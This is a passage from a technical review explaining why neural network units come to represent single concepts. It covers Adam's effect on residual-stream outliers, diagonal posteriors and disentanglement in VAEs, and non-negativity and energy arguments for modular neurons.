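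Only part of that difference comes from the broken symmetry. Adam also gives weights with small gradients relatively large steps, which weakens gradient descent's tendency to fit the largest components of the matrix first. To separate the two effects, Singh tested a version of Adam that shared one *v* across each row of *U* and *V*, so that it commuted with rotations of the hidden units but still used different step sizes for different rows. Its error was 0.461, so restoring the symmetry closed about 30 per cent of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam.

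The groups were also less clearly divided in other conditions. On larger matrices, Shampoo usually did worse than Adam, and one of the coordinate-wise rules recovered the matrix almost perfectly when Singh lowered its learning rate slowly enough. Whether a rule commutes with rotations does not by itself determine how good its solution is.

Singh found the same dependence on coordinates in the attention heads of a small transformer trained on modular addition. Attention compares tokens, the words or word pieces of a text, using query and key vectors. Rotating both sets of vectors together leaves every comparison unchanged. Singh trained pairs of networks that initially differed only by such rotations on the same data in the same order. After one step of Adam, their outputs differed about 10,000 times more than those of two networks whose weights differed by a tiny random amount. By the end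 of training, the matrices that determine the comparisons differed by 56 per cent. With gradient descent, only rounding errors caused the rotated pairs to diverge.

This shows that Adam's solution depends on the axes, even though they make no difference to the loss. The solution need not line up with them, because an update rule could be sensitive to the axes and still leave every concept spread over many units.

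### Large coordinates in the residual stream

The residual stream of a transformer is a good place to look for the optimiser's influence. Layers read from it and write to it through weight matrices, and no activation function acts directly on its coordinates. Rotating the stream and adjusting those matrices to match leaves the model's function almost unchanged, so the architecture gives features little reason to align with the coordinates. A feature pointing in a random direction should contribute about 1/√*d* of its size to each coordinate, or about 3 per cent when *d* is 1,280.

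Trained models do not fit this picture. Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), of the AI company Anthropic, investigated the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In a model with 200 million parameters, they counted values whose size exceeded 6 as outliers and found them in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer.

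To measure the effect without choosing a threshold, they used kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. For one activation vector with mean coordinate μ, it is

kurtosis = mean of (*h_i* − μ)⁴ / [mean of (*h_i* − μ)²]².

If features point in random directions, their coordinates should be roughly normally distributed, with a kurtosis of about 3. At the other extreme, a vector with a single nonzero coordinate out of 1,280 has a kurtosis of nearly 1,280. The real activations had a kurtosis far above 3. After a random rotation, their kurtosis was almost exactly 3, so the high values were specific to the original axes.

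Elhage and colleagues first considered normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters a layer. The usual version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average coordinate and gives every coordinate its own learned scale, so it can favour some axes. When they replaced it with a version that has a single scale and no subtraction, the outliers remained.

Rounding error is another possible cause, but the evidence is against it. Computers lose digits when they add numbers of very different sizes, so keeping large and small features in separate coordinates might help. However, Elhage and colleagues found that rotating the whole trained model barely changed its loss. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, and these performed as well as the original.

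The models with built-in rotations also helped locate the source of the outliers. In one, every layer used the same rotation. The stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the large coordinates reappeared when the rotation was undone to return the activations to the coordinates of the layers' weights. In the other model, every read and write had its own rotation, and only slight traces of the outliers remained. The large coordinates therefore seem to build up when many layers share the same axes. Elhage and colleagues concluded by elimination that Adam was the strongest remaining source of a preference for those axes, but they did not claim to have proved it.

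### Removing the outliers

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested the explanation by changing the optimiser. Its method, OrthoAdam, applies a fixed random rotation to the gradient, computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. It keeps separate step sizes, but along random directions instead of the axes of the weights.

The table compares training rules in GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The two models trained with gradient descent had eight times as many training steps as the others.

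| Training rule | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

Like Adam, RMSProp scales each weight's step using a running average of its squared gradients, and also produced outliers. The comparison with OrthoAdam is the most informative, because OrthoAdam removed the outliers and its models predicted text about as well as models given the same amount of training with Adam.

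The optimiser was one of several causes. All five models also used single-scale normalisation and a modified form of attention. Ordinary attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere, often on the first token. The modified version, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator so that the weights can all be small. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but restored ordinary attention, the kurtosis rose to 323. It rose to 381 with a separate scale for each coordinate, and to 188 with LayerNorm.

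The symmetry argument can account for the last two figures, because both forms of normalisation scale each coordinate separately. It doesn't account for the first, because attention weights apply to tokens, not coordinates, so ordinary attention does not favour any axis by itself. Something else in these models presumably favoured certain axes, but the experiments do not identify it.

In longer training runs, OrthoAdam sharply reduced kurtosis for all tokens only when combined with a change to ordinary attention. In a GPT-2 model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone lowered the average kurtosis from 142 to 20 for tokens after the first, but only from 515 to 446 for the first token. In a model with Llama 2's architecture, it made almost no difference to either. Adding softmax-1 lowered both figures to about 10 or less in both models. In the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the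 two changes together reduced the kurtosis for later tokens from 352 to 3.0, while perplexity stayed at about 13.

### Large values and concepts

An axis can have large values without representing a concept. Suppose one coordinate equals 50 for every text, while another equals 1 for French texts and 0 for all others. The constant coordinate greatly raises the kurtosis but carries no information about the text. The French coordinate hardly affects the kurtosis among a thousand coordinates of ordinary size, even though it represents a concept perfectly.

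Kaul and colleagues think their outliers resemble the first kind. The same coordinates had extreme values whatever the input, so they suggest that these coordinates are artefacts of the optimiser and don't represent a meaningful feature. The models' unchanged perplexity fits this view, because it means good predictions don't require the outliers. But perplexity could also stay the same if the outliers had a useful role that other directions can take over.

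A kurtosis of 3 also does not prove that the axes are ordinary, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, activations could be normally distributed along privileged axes too. OrthoAdam might therefore remove the outliers and still leave some concepts aligned with single coordinates. To test this, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with Adam and OrthoAdam, and compare how well single coordinates match known concepts before and after a random rotation. Singh's experiments do not test this either, because they measure whether training recovers a matrix or keeps rotated networks equivalent.

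The evidence on activation functions is more relevant to concepts, because Bird found neurons that responded to groups of inputs with a shared meaning. It also suggests that privileged axes should matter more in some parts of a transformer than in others. An activation function acts on each neuron separately in the feed-forward layers, so the neurons' axes are special there under any training rule. The argument for special axes in the residual stream depends on the optimiser and normalisation.

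The optimiser's role may also change as training methods change. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) show in *ARO* that several recent optimisers, including Muon, can be described as rotating the gradient into new coordinates, taking a step there and rotating back. Their own version trained language models with up to 8 billion active parameters about 1.3 times as efficiently as a common variant of Adam. Fast training therefore does not depend on separate steps along the original axes. However, developers commonly still use Adam-style updates for the word vectors at a language model's input and output, even when they train the hidden layers with a newer method. Those vectors share coordinates with the residual stream, so Adam could still give the residual stream's axes a special role.

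## Why do variational autoencoders often give each factor its own latent unit?

A single unit in a VAE's latent vector, the short vector between the encoder and the decoder, often corresponds to a single factor. In a VAE trained on faces, for example, changing one unit may turn the head and leave the rest of the picture almost unchanged. The VAE was not designed to produce this disentanglement, and most of the training objective does not affect which axes the network uses. The leading explanation is that the encoder adds noise to each unit separately.

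### The objective, term by term

For a picture *x*, the encoder outputs two numbers for each latent unit *j*, a mean μ_*j* and a standard deviation σ_*j*. The latent vector *z* is the vector of means plus random noise:

*z_j* = μ_*j* + σ_*j* ε_*j*,

where the ε_*j* are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The distribution of *z* for a given picture is the approximate posterior. Its covariance matrix has the variances σ_*j*² on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so researchers call it a diagonal posterior. The decoder turns *z* into a picture *d*(*z*). Training minimises the average over all pictures of

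E‖*x* − *d*(*z*)‖² / 2*s*² + (β/2) Σ_*j* (μ_*j*² + σ_*j*² − log σ_*j*² − 1).

The first term is the reconstruction error, averaged over the noise. The constant *s*² is the assumed variance of the pixel noise, and a smaller *s* increases the penalty for errors. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior, a standard normal distribution. Its μ_*j*² part keeps the means close to zero, and the other three parts are lowest when σ_*j* is 1. Reducing σ_*j* from 1 to 0.1, so that the latent unit carries a precise value, adds 1.8 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) to this term.

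When β is 1, minimising the sum raises a lower bound on the log probability that the model assigns to the training pictures. Models with other values of β are called β-VAEs, and researchers usually set β above 1 to encourage disentanglement.

### Rotations that the data cannot rule out

If the encoder could output any normal distribution, including one with correlated noise, rotating the latent space would not change the value of the objective, as Rolínek and colleagues prove. The reconstruction error would stay the same because the decoder can undo the rotation, and the KL divergence would stay the same because the standard normal prior is the same in every direction.

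Locatello and others proved a broader impossibility result in 2019. Infinitely many latent representations give the same distribution of pictures, so unlabelled data alone cannot identify the true one (summarised in Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026, *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*). This holds even if the prior has no rotational symmetry. Suppose two independent factors are uniform between 0 and 1. We can transform each to follow the same normal distribution, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and transform each result back to a uniform distribution. The two new factors are again independent and uniform, but each depends on both of the old ones. A decoder that first reverses these steps produces the same pictures with the same frequencies.

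Under the theorem, disentanglement is still possible, but it requires an additional restriction on the model or the data, called an inductive bias.

The diagonal posterior is one such restriction. Suppose the noise in two units is uncorrelated, with variances 0.1 and 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both variances are 0.55 and the covariance is ±0.45. An ordinary VAE encoder cannot output correlated noise, so it cannot produce the rotated copy. Rolínek and colleagues assume that developers adopted the diagonal form mainly because it made computation easier.

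### How noise favours orthogonal columns

The next step is to work out what the noise costs. Close to the mean, the decoder is roughly linear:

*d*(*z*) ≈ *d*(μ) + *J*(*z* − μ).

Column *j* of the matrix *J*, the decoder's Jacobian, describes how the picture changes as unit *j* increases. Let *c_j* be the length of this column. Because the noise is independent between units, it adds Σ *c_j*²σ_*j*² to the expected squared error. With β equal to 1, the part of the objective that depends on the noise is

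½ Σ_*j* (*c_j*²σ_*j*²/*s*² + σ_*j*² − log σ_*j*² − 1).

The best noise level for each unit is σ_*j*² = 1/(1 + *c_j*²/*s*²), so units with a larger effect on the picture get less noise. Substituting this value leaves a cost of

½ Σ_*j* log(1 + *c_j*²/*s*²).

If *s* is small compared with the column lengths, the 1 inside the logarithm hardly matters. The cost is then approximately half the logarithm of the product of the squared column lengths, plus a term that is the same for every rotation.

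Rotating the latent space changes the lengths of the columns of the Jacobian *J* but not the determinant of *J*ᵀ*J*, which is the squared volume of the box that the columns span. By Hadamard's inequality, the product of the squared lengths is at least this determinant, with equality only when the columns are orthogonal. The noise therefore increases the loss least when the columns are orthogonal.

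For example, let the columns be (3, 0) and (0, 1), with lengths 3 and 1. The product of their squared lengths is 9. A 45-degree rotation replaces them with

(3, 1)/√2 and (−3, 1)/√2.

Both now have a squared length of 5, so the product is 25, although the determinant is still 9. The rotation raises the loss by ½ log(25/9), or about 0.51 nats per picture. This figure is accurate only when *s* is small. When *s* is 1, the full formula gives 0.29.

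In the rotated space, the decoder multiplies noise along one diagonal by 3 and noise along the other by 1. The noise with the lowest loss would form an ellipse that is narrow along the first diagonal and longer along the second. An encoder with a full covariance matrix can produce this ellipse, so the rotation does not raise its loss. An encoder with a diagonal covariance matrix cannot, because it can only stretch its noise along the axes.

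Rolínek and colleagues make a similar calculation but keep the KL term fixed and compare reconstruction errors. In their example, a 45-degree rotation more than doubles the lowest error that the noise can cause, from 24.5 to 52.4.

They extend the result to nonlinear decoders by assuming that each unit either has very little noise or is inactive, meaning that it carries almost nothing but noise and the decoder ignores it. In their experiments, the simplified KL term that follows from this assumption stayed within 3 per cent of the true one for at least the last 90 per cent of training. They then prove that minimising the error due to noise, for a fixed KL term, makes the columns orthogonal at every picture. The proof assumes that the rotation can be chosen freely at each picture, but a real decoder uses the same weights for all pictures, so it may not be able to make all these rotations at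 once.

### When two factors have equal effects

If both columns have length 3, a rotation leaves two columns of length 3 at right angles. The loss does not change, so the mechanism does not favour any orientation. Such ties can easily occur in pictures. For example, moving a round ball slightly left changes a picture as much as moving it up by the same distance, so orthogonality does not favour horizontal and vertical coordinates over diagonal ones.

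Rolínek and colleagues tested this case with points from a square, which they placed in three-dimensional space and stretched along one side by different amounts. They trained β-VAEs with linear encoders and decoders on these points. Their disentanglement score is high when the unit that best predicts a factor does so much better than the second-best unit. The middle column of the table gives the penalty for a 45-degree rotation, calculated with the formula for small *s*.

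| Ratio of the two sides | Cost of rotation (nats) | Disentanglement score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.51 ± 0.28 |
| 1.2 | 0.017 | 0.76 ± 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.080 | 0.98 ± 0.06 |

With equal sides, each training run ended in a different rotation. At a ratio of 1.2, the scores still varied widely between runs, which is unsurprising because a rotation there increases the loss only slightly. Rolínek and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even a small difference in scale removes the problem.

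The experiment also shows that these VAEs do not search for independent factors. Positions along the two sides of a square are independent, but positions along its diagonals are not, since a point at the end of one diagonal must be in the middle of the other. A method that searched for independent factors could therefore have found the sides. The linear VAE behaved like principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most and also has no preferred directions in a square.

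### Taking the constraint away

If the diagonal posterior causes the alignment, a VAE with a full covariance matrix should lose it. Rolínek and colleagues compared the two kinds of VAE on dSprites, a set of artificial images of simple shapes that vary in type, size, orientation and position. They also measured how far the columns of the decoder's Jacobian were from orthogonal, with 0 meaning exactly orthogonal.

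| Model | Distance from orthogonality | Disentanglement score |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, diagonal posterior | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| VAE, diagonal posterior | 1.08 | 0.21 |
| β-VAE, full posterior | 1.73 | 0.12 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 1.62 | 0.09 |

With the full posterior, the columns were almost as far from orthogonal as those of a random decoder, which had a distance of 1.86. Among separate runs of the same β-VAE, those with more orthogonal columns tended to have higher disentanglement scores. But the best average score was only 0.33, so many factors in these pictures did not have their own unit.

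Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, repeated the comparison on dSprites across a range of β values, using ten latent units and averaging over five runs. Disentanglement and the orthogonality of the columns both broadly increased with β when the posteriors were diagonal, but there was no clear trend with full posteriors.

Allen also trained both kinds of model on photographs of faces. The most active units of the diagonal model controlled separate features, such as the shade of the background, the direction of the face and the lighting, more clearly than those of the full model. The diagonal model's units divided fairly sharply into active and inactive, whereas in the full model activity declined gradually from one unit to the next. The two models reconstructed the photographs about equally well. These photographs have no list of true factors, so the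 evidence that a unit controls one feature comes from looking at the pictures.

Simon and colleagues used a different replacement, a normalising flow, and kept the rest of the β-VAE unchanged. A normalising flow is an invertible network that can turn simple noise into noise with correlations and curved shapes. The table shows averages over ten random seeds for dSprites and for 3DShapes, a set of pictures of simple solid objects. The first measure is the degree to which each unit captures at most one factor, which Wu and colleagues also measured for the style channels of StyleGAN2. The second, the mutual information gap, compares how much information the best and second-best units carry about each factor.

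| Pictures and measure | Diagonal posterior | Flow posterior |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, one factor per unit | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |
| dSprites, information gap | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.02 |
| 3DShapes, one factor per unit | 0.53 ± 0.30 | 0.18 ± 0.04 |
| 3DShapes, information gap | 0.23 ± 0.18 | 0.06 ± 0.02 |

Three other measures also fell on both sets of pictures. This counts against the popular explanation that VAEs disentangle because the prior pushes their units towards statistical independence. A more flexible posterior can match the prior more closely, so if independence were enough, the flow should have improved disentanglement.

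A flow allows non-normal noise as well as correlations between units. But the full normal posteriors of Rolínek and Allen allowed only the correlations and had the same effect. Together, the three comparisons are good evidence that the diagonal posterior is a major cause of disentanglement in VAEs.

Independence between units still seems to contribute. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, two variants of the β-VAE that add a penalty on dependence, raised the first dSprites score from 0.19 to 0.25 and 0.30 respectively. Simon and colleagues therefore attribute disentanglement to both the prior and the diagonal posterior.

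### Why the result varies between runs

The linear approximation makes the effect of the noise look tidier than it is. Allen works from an exact condition for the best normal posterior:

Σ⁻¹ = *I* + (1/β*s*²) E[*J*ᵀ*J* − Σ_*p* *r_p* *H_p*].

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the posterior, *I* is the identity matrix, and E is the average over latent vectors drawn from the posterior. The number *r_p* is the error in pixel *p*, and *H_p* is the matrix of that pixel's second derivatives, which describes how the decoder curves. For a linear decoder, the last term vanishes and the average makes no difference. If the best posterior for such a decoder is diagonal, *J*ᵀ*J* must be diagonal too, so the columns of *J* are orthogonal.

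With a nonlinear decoder, a diagonal Σ guarantees less. The average of *J*ᵀ*J* can be diagonal even if the columns of *J* are not orthogonal at any particular point. The off-diagonal entries of the two terms inside the average can also cancel, so neither term has to be diagonal. The condition applies only to the parts of the latent space where the encoder places images. Allen suggests that these gaps may explain why disentanglement in VAEs is unreliable. The wide spread between seeds on 3DShapes is an example.

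The formula also suggests why β matters. Apart from a change in the learning rate, raising β has the same effect on training as assuming noisier pixels. The posteriors become wider and overlap more, so the condition holds in more of the latent space. Reconstructions also become blurrier, because the decoder produces a weighted average of several pictures where posteriors overlap. When Allen lowered β from 1 to 0.001 during training on dSprites, the model had both good disentanglement and sharp reconstructions. Rolínek and colleagues observed that a very high β makes so many units inactive that fewer active units remain than there are factors.

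Allen disputes an earlier proof of the link between the posterior and the Jacobian, by Reizinger and others in 2022, which Simon and colleagues cite in support of their own account. According to Allen, one step of it relies on the inequality

|‖*a*‖² − ‖*b*‖²| ≤ ‖*a* − *b*‖².

This is false for *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, where the left side is 3 and the right side is 1. The experiments with full and flow posteriors do not depend on that proof.

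### From orthogonal axes to concepts

Orthogonal columns alone do not guarantee that a unit matches a true factor. For example, the position of a ball on a field can be described by two distances, *x* and *y*, or by its distance *r* from a corner and an angle θ. Both descriptions satisfy orthogonality, because changing *x* moves the ball perpendicular to the direction it moves when *y* changes, and changing *r* moves it outwards while changing θ moves it sideways.

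Allen's theory distinguishes them with a second condition. It starts from independent latent units and calls a representation disentangled if the probability density of the generated pictures splits into independent factors, one for each unit. If *p_i* is the density of unit *i* under the prior, and the columns are orthogonal, the density at *d*(*z*) is

*p*₁(*z*₁)/*c*₁(*z*) × *p*₂(*z*₂)/*c*₂(*z*) × …

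A longer column spreads the same probability over a larger range of pictures, so the lengths appear in the denominators. For the factors to be independent, each length *c_i* must depend only on its own unit *z_i*. Allen proves that orthogonal columns and this condition on their lengths are together necessary and sufficient for disentanglement in this sense. The coordinates *x* and *y* meet both conditions, but polar coordinates fail the second because the column for θ has length *r*, which means that the same small change in θ moves a distant ball further than a near one.

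Allen also proves that a VAE recovers the true factors, up to order and sign, if it reproduces the density of the noiseless pictures and if both the true generating process and the decoder satisfy these conditions. The theorem excludes ties, such as two equal columns. It does not show that training will meet the conditions.

Simon and colleagues object to defining concepts by statistical independence, because hair length and gender are different concepts even though they are statistically related. They instead propose functional orthogonality, in which each concept changes the picture in a direction at right angles to those of the others. To choose between descriptions such as (*x*, *y*) and (*r*, θ), they also require every combination of values to be possible. On a rectangular field, any *x* can occur with any *y*, but the largest possible *r* depends on the angle, so *x* and *y* are the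 right factors. If the ball could move only within a quarter of a ring, *r* and θ would be the right factors by the same rule.

They prove that these requirements identify the factors up to order and a rescaling of each factor, even when the factors depend on one another. The proof also assumes that any interaction between factors already shows when they vary one at a time. This assumption is hard to check for a trained network because it is a condition on pairs of possible models. Some such condition seems necessary, because Buchholz and others proved, as Allen notes, that orthogonal columns alone do not identify the factors. The theorem does not cover the usual VAE prior, in which every factor is normally distributed, because it requires factors with a limited range. A companion theorem for independent factors allows at most one of them to be normally distributed.

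To test the theory, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalising flows, this time as generative models, on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Ordinary flows fitted the data but did not recover the factors, even though their training also favours independent units. Adding a penalty for non-orthogonal columns improved recovery substantially, often making it nearly perfect, and worked about as well for dependent factors as for independent ones. The penalty, taken from earlier work by Gresele and others, is the sum of the logarithms of the column lengths, minus half the logarithm of the determinant of *J*ᵀ*J*. For the rotated columns in the example with lengths 3 and 1, it equals the same 0.51. The researchers built the data to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment supports the theorem but does not show that human concepts satisfy those assumptions.

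Many human concepts probably don't change a picture in orthogonal directions. Suppose a picture has two pixels, one for a face and one for the background. A brighter lamp raises both pixels by 1, and lighter skin raises only the face pixel by 1. The columns for lamp and skin are (1, 1) and (1, 0), which are 45 degrees apart. The product of their squared lengths is 2, but the determinant of the matrix they form is 1, so giving each concept its own unit raises the loss by ½ log 2, or about 0.35 nats, compared with using orthogonal axes.

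If lamp and skin vary independently and equally, a linear VAE would learn the axes that PCA gives, which are the directions of largest variance rather than the two concepts. The first unit brightens both pixels, the face more than the background. The second brightens the background and darkens the face. The first unit has a correlation of 0.85 with the lamp and 0.53 with the skin, so someone inspecting it might label it "lighting" and miss that it also responds to skin.

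These directions also depend on how the pictures are recorded. Giving background pixels more weight in the reconstruction error would change the angles between the columns, and therefore the units, even though the concepts of lamp and skin would stay the same. A VAE is most likely to give a concept its own unit if the concept changes the picture in a direction perpendicular to those of the other concepts, has an effect of a different size, and occurs in every combination with them. Background colour and facial expression come fairly close to meeting these conditions because they mostly affect different pixels.

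This account fits text less easily, because words do not vary continuously as pixels do. In *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention*, Felhi (2023) built two VAEs for sentences that use attention to connect words with latent variables. Without labelled examples, the first learned to represent and control the main syntactic roles of a sentence separately, and the second learned to separate syntax from meaning. Felhi credits the design of the attention mechanism for this separation. Each latent variable in these models is a vector, so a role such as the subject can have its own group of units rather than a single unit.

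## When is one concept per neuron the cheapest code?

The explanation of disentanglement in VAEs depends on noise in each latent unit, which most networks don't have. Another group of theories doesn't need noise, but assumes that activations can't be negative and that larger activations use more energy. Both assumptions come from neuroscience, since a nerve cell can't fire fewer than zero times a second and each firing uses energy. Artificial networks have rough equivalents. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, which penalises large weights, though not large activations directly.

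### Why mixing needs a larger bias

Suppose two independent factors, *s*₁ and *s*₂, each range evenly from −1 to 1. A unit that stores *s*₁ alone must add a constant, its bias, of at least 1 to avoid negative activations. The cheapest way to store each factor in its own unit is therefore

*h*₁ = *s*₁ + 1 and *h*₂ = *s*₂ + 1.

Rotating the factors first could give

*h*₁ = 0.8*s*₁ − 0.6*s*₂ + *b* and *h*₂ = 0.6*s*₁ + 0.8*s*₂ + *b*.

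Because the factors are independent, *s*₁ is sometimes close to −1 while *s*₂ is close to 1. The first unit in the rotated code therefore needs a bias of 1.4, and so does the second. Both codes carry the same information and vary by the same amount, but the separate code has an energy of 2.67 and the rotated one 4.59, where energy is the average squared activation summed over both units.

In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved that when independent factors have the same variance and the same symmetric range, each unit in the cheapest codes depends on at most one factor. The proof holds for any number of factors and covers all linear codes with non-negative activations and a fixed total variance. If the total variance were not fixed, the cheapest code would store nothing.

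Their second theorem replaces this condition with a task, in which the network receives only mixtures of the factors and must reconstruct those mixtures exactly with a linear readout. The cheapest codes again have at most one factor per unit, provided that the mixtures preserve right angles between the factors, the activations are a linear function of the factors, and the readout weights have a fixed total size. The published theorem omitted the linearity assumption and required only that the size of the readout weights be finite. Whittington and colleagues later corrected it and gave a counterexample to the original.

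These theorems predict that each neuron encodes one concept, but they allow several neurons to encode the same concept. Four copies of a neuron, each at half strength, use as much energy as the original, because 4 × (1/2)² = 1.

In simulations, small linear networks separated six factors into different units only when activations were non-negative and the training objective penalised both activations and weights. A penalty that encouraged sparse activity did not separate them. When the inputs were nonlinear functions of the factors, the early layers of a deeper network mixed the factors and the later layers separated them.

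Whittington and colleagues also tested a VAE on 3DShapes. The KL term already penalises the squares of the latent means, so they only had to apply a ReLU to the means and penalise the weights. The model's mutual information gap was generally higher than that of any β-VAE they trained, and adding a ReLU to the β-VAEs also improved their scores. These models still had independent noise in each unit, which favours disentanglement by itself, but the comparison with and without the ReLU suggests that non-negativity also contributes.

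### When both factors reach their extremes

Mixing factors in one neuron is inefficient when the factors can reach their extremes together. Independence guarantees that they can, but dependent factors may also do so. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly when dependent factors make mixing inefficient.

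They compared one mixed neuron with two separate ones:

*h* = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *b*, or *h*′ = *s*₁ + *b*′ and *h*″ = *s*₂ + *b*″.

Suppose that the factors are uncorrelated, have a mean of zero and range from −1 to 1. The parts of the energy that depend on variance are then equal, so mixing is cheaper when

*b*² < *b*′² + *b*″².

The separate neurons each need a bias of 1, so the right side is 2. If some input has both factors at −1, the mixed neuron needs a bias of 2, so the left side is 4. If *s*₁ + *s*₂ never falls below −1.2, a bias of 1.2 is enough, and the left side is only 1.44. The two sides are equal when the mixed neuron's bias is √2, or about 1.41.

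The full theorem covers linear autoencoders that reconstruct every factor exactly while minimising the energy of their activations and weights. Subtract each factor's mean and, if necessary, reverse its sign so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. For two factors, the best code is then modular, meaning that each neuron depends on only one factor, if and only if

(min(*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂))² + 2*w*₁*w*₂ cov(*s*₁, *s*₂) > (*w*₁ min *s*₁)² + (*w*₂ min *s*₂)²

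for every pair of nonzero weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. The minima are over the whole dataset. The condition does not depend on how heavily the objective penalises weights relative to activations.

An equivalent geometric test is to plot every input as a point whose coordinates are its factors, then draw the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. The best code is modular if and only if the hull encloses an ellipse that depends only on the factors' minima and correlations. In the example, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. A full square of data encloses it, but removing a large enough piece from one corner leaves part of the circle outside the hull.

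Dorrell and colleagues showed how precise the condition is with two datasets that differed by a single point. With the point, the hull enclosed the ellipse and every neuron in the optimal code depended on only one factor, but without it, some neurons were mixed. This sensitivity comes partly from requiring perfect reconstruction. When they let the network give up some accuracy to save energy, it ignored very rare points.

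Correlation alone need not cause mixing. Suppose all four corners of the square occur in the data, and take *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = −1. The inequality becomes 4 − 2 cov(*s*₁, *s*₂) > 2, which fails only if the covariance reaches 1. In this range, that would make the two factors identical. Hair length and gender, for example, could have separate neurons even though they are correlated, as long as every combination of their extremes occurs. Simon and colleagues reached a similar requirement by starting from the directions in which concepts change a picture.

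Dorrell and colleagues then trained nonlinear networks on three tasks: locating a lit pixel, reconstructing a set of factors, and reconstructing images of a realistic scene. Removing the corners of the data caused much more mixing than removing points from the middle or adding correlations that left the corners in place. The image model restricted each latent unit to a limited set of values instead of requiring non-negative activations, so its agreement with the theory is only qualitative.

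In another of their simulations, a recurrent network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron responded to only one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would have classified the third object's neurons as mixed. Some neurons that look polysemantic may therefore be selective for a concept that the researcher did not consider.

*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) shows that if neurons' responses are different enough from one another, the optimal pattern of similarities between inputs determines those responses. Such similarities usually don't determine individual neurons' responses, because rotating a layer changes the responses but not the similarities. The result partly justifies studying neurons one at a time.

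### Recovering factors from labels

These theorems mostly assume that a layer is a linear function of the factors. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when training would make it linear. They study classifiers, which learn to predict a label *y* from an input *x*.

In their model, an unknown function turns *n* factors *s* into the input. The function can be nonlinear but must be continuous and invertible, so the input preserves all the information about the factors. The true probabilities of the labels are a softmax of the scores *w_y*·*s*, where *w_y* is a vector of weights for label *y*.

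The network turns the input into *m* activations, *h*(*s*), and predicts the label with another softmax over the scores *u_y*·*h*(*s*). The differences between the true weight vectors *w_y* span *r* dimensions. If *r* is less than *n*, the labels depend on only *r* combinations of the factors.

In some data, the label comes first and influences the factors, as when a person thinks of a digit and then draws it. In other data, the factors come first, as when someone labels an existing photograph. Zhou and Klindt call the first case "generative", referring to the order of events, not the type of network.

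Suppose there are enough units, so that *m* is at least *r*. The network can then match the true probabilities exactly, and cross-entropy is lowest when it does. The log-odds must then match too, so

(*u_y* − *u_y*′)·*h*(*s*) = (*w_y* − *w_y*′)·*s*

for every pair of labels. The right side is linear in the factors, so every part of *h* that the readout uses must be linear too. Every best solution has the form

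*h*(*s*) = *As* + ν(*s*),

where *A* is a fixed matrix of rank *r* and the readout ignores ν(*s*). The ignored part can be any function of the factors. As in the log-odds arguments for language models, *A* can mix the factors in any way that keeps the information the labels need.

If there are fewer than *r* units, the best solution is nonlinear except in special coincidences. The proof assumes that the best solution is linear and derives a contradiction. With too few units, a linear code produces no activation for some nonzero settings of the factors, and the network then gives every label the same probability. For this to be optimal, all the readout vectors *u_y* must be equal, so the network would make the same uniform prediction for every input. But another linear code does better, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the best.

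This theorem requires factors that can vary in all *n* dimensions at once, so it does not cover data in which only a few of many factors are active at a time, which is the usual setting for superposition. A nonlinear code also does not necessarily put more concepts in each unit.

### One factor per neuron

For the stronger result, Zhou and Klindt consider data in which the label comes first. Their theorem assumes that:

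- a fixed, continuous and invertible function turns the factors into inputs;
- the factors are never negative and, within each class, are independent and exponentially distributed, with a rate λ_*i*(*y*) for factor *i* in class *y*;
- the product of the rates is the same for every class, and all classes are equally common;
- the rates differ enough between classes for the labels to depend on all *n* factors, which requires more than *n* classes;
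- the layer has exactly *n* units, whose activations are continuous and never negative, and a linear readout and softmax predict the label from them;
- the total variance of the activations within classes is fixed;
- training reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy and, among the solutions that do, selects the one with the smallest average squared activation.

Under these conditions, each unit equals one factor times a positive constant, and every factor has its own unit.

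The third assumption makes the label probabilities a softmax of linear scores. Within a class, the density of the factors is

p(*s* | *y*) = λ₁(*y*) × … × λ_*n*(*y*) × exp(−λ₁(*y*)*s*₁ − … − λ_*n*(*y*)*s_n*).

If the product in front is the same for every class and the classes are equally common, the product and the class priors cancel when Bayes' rule turns this expression into the probability of a label. Only the exponent remains, so the true weights are the negative rates.

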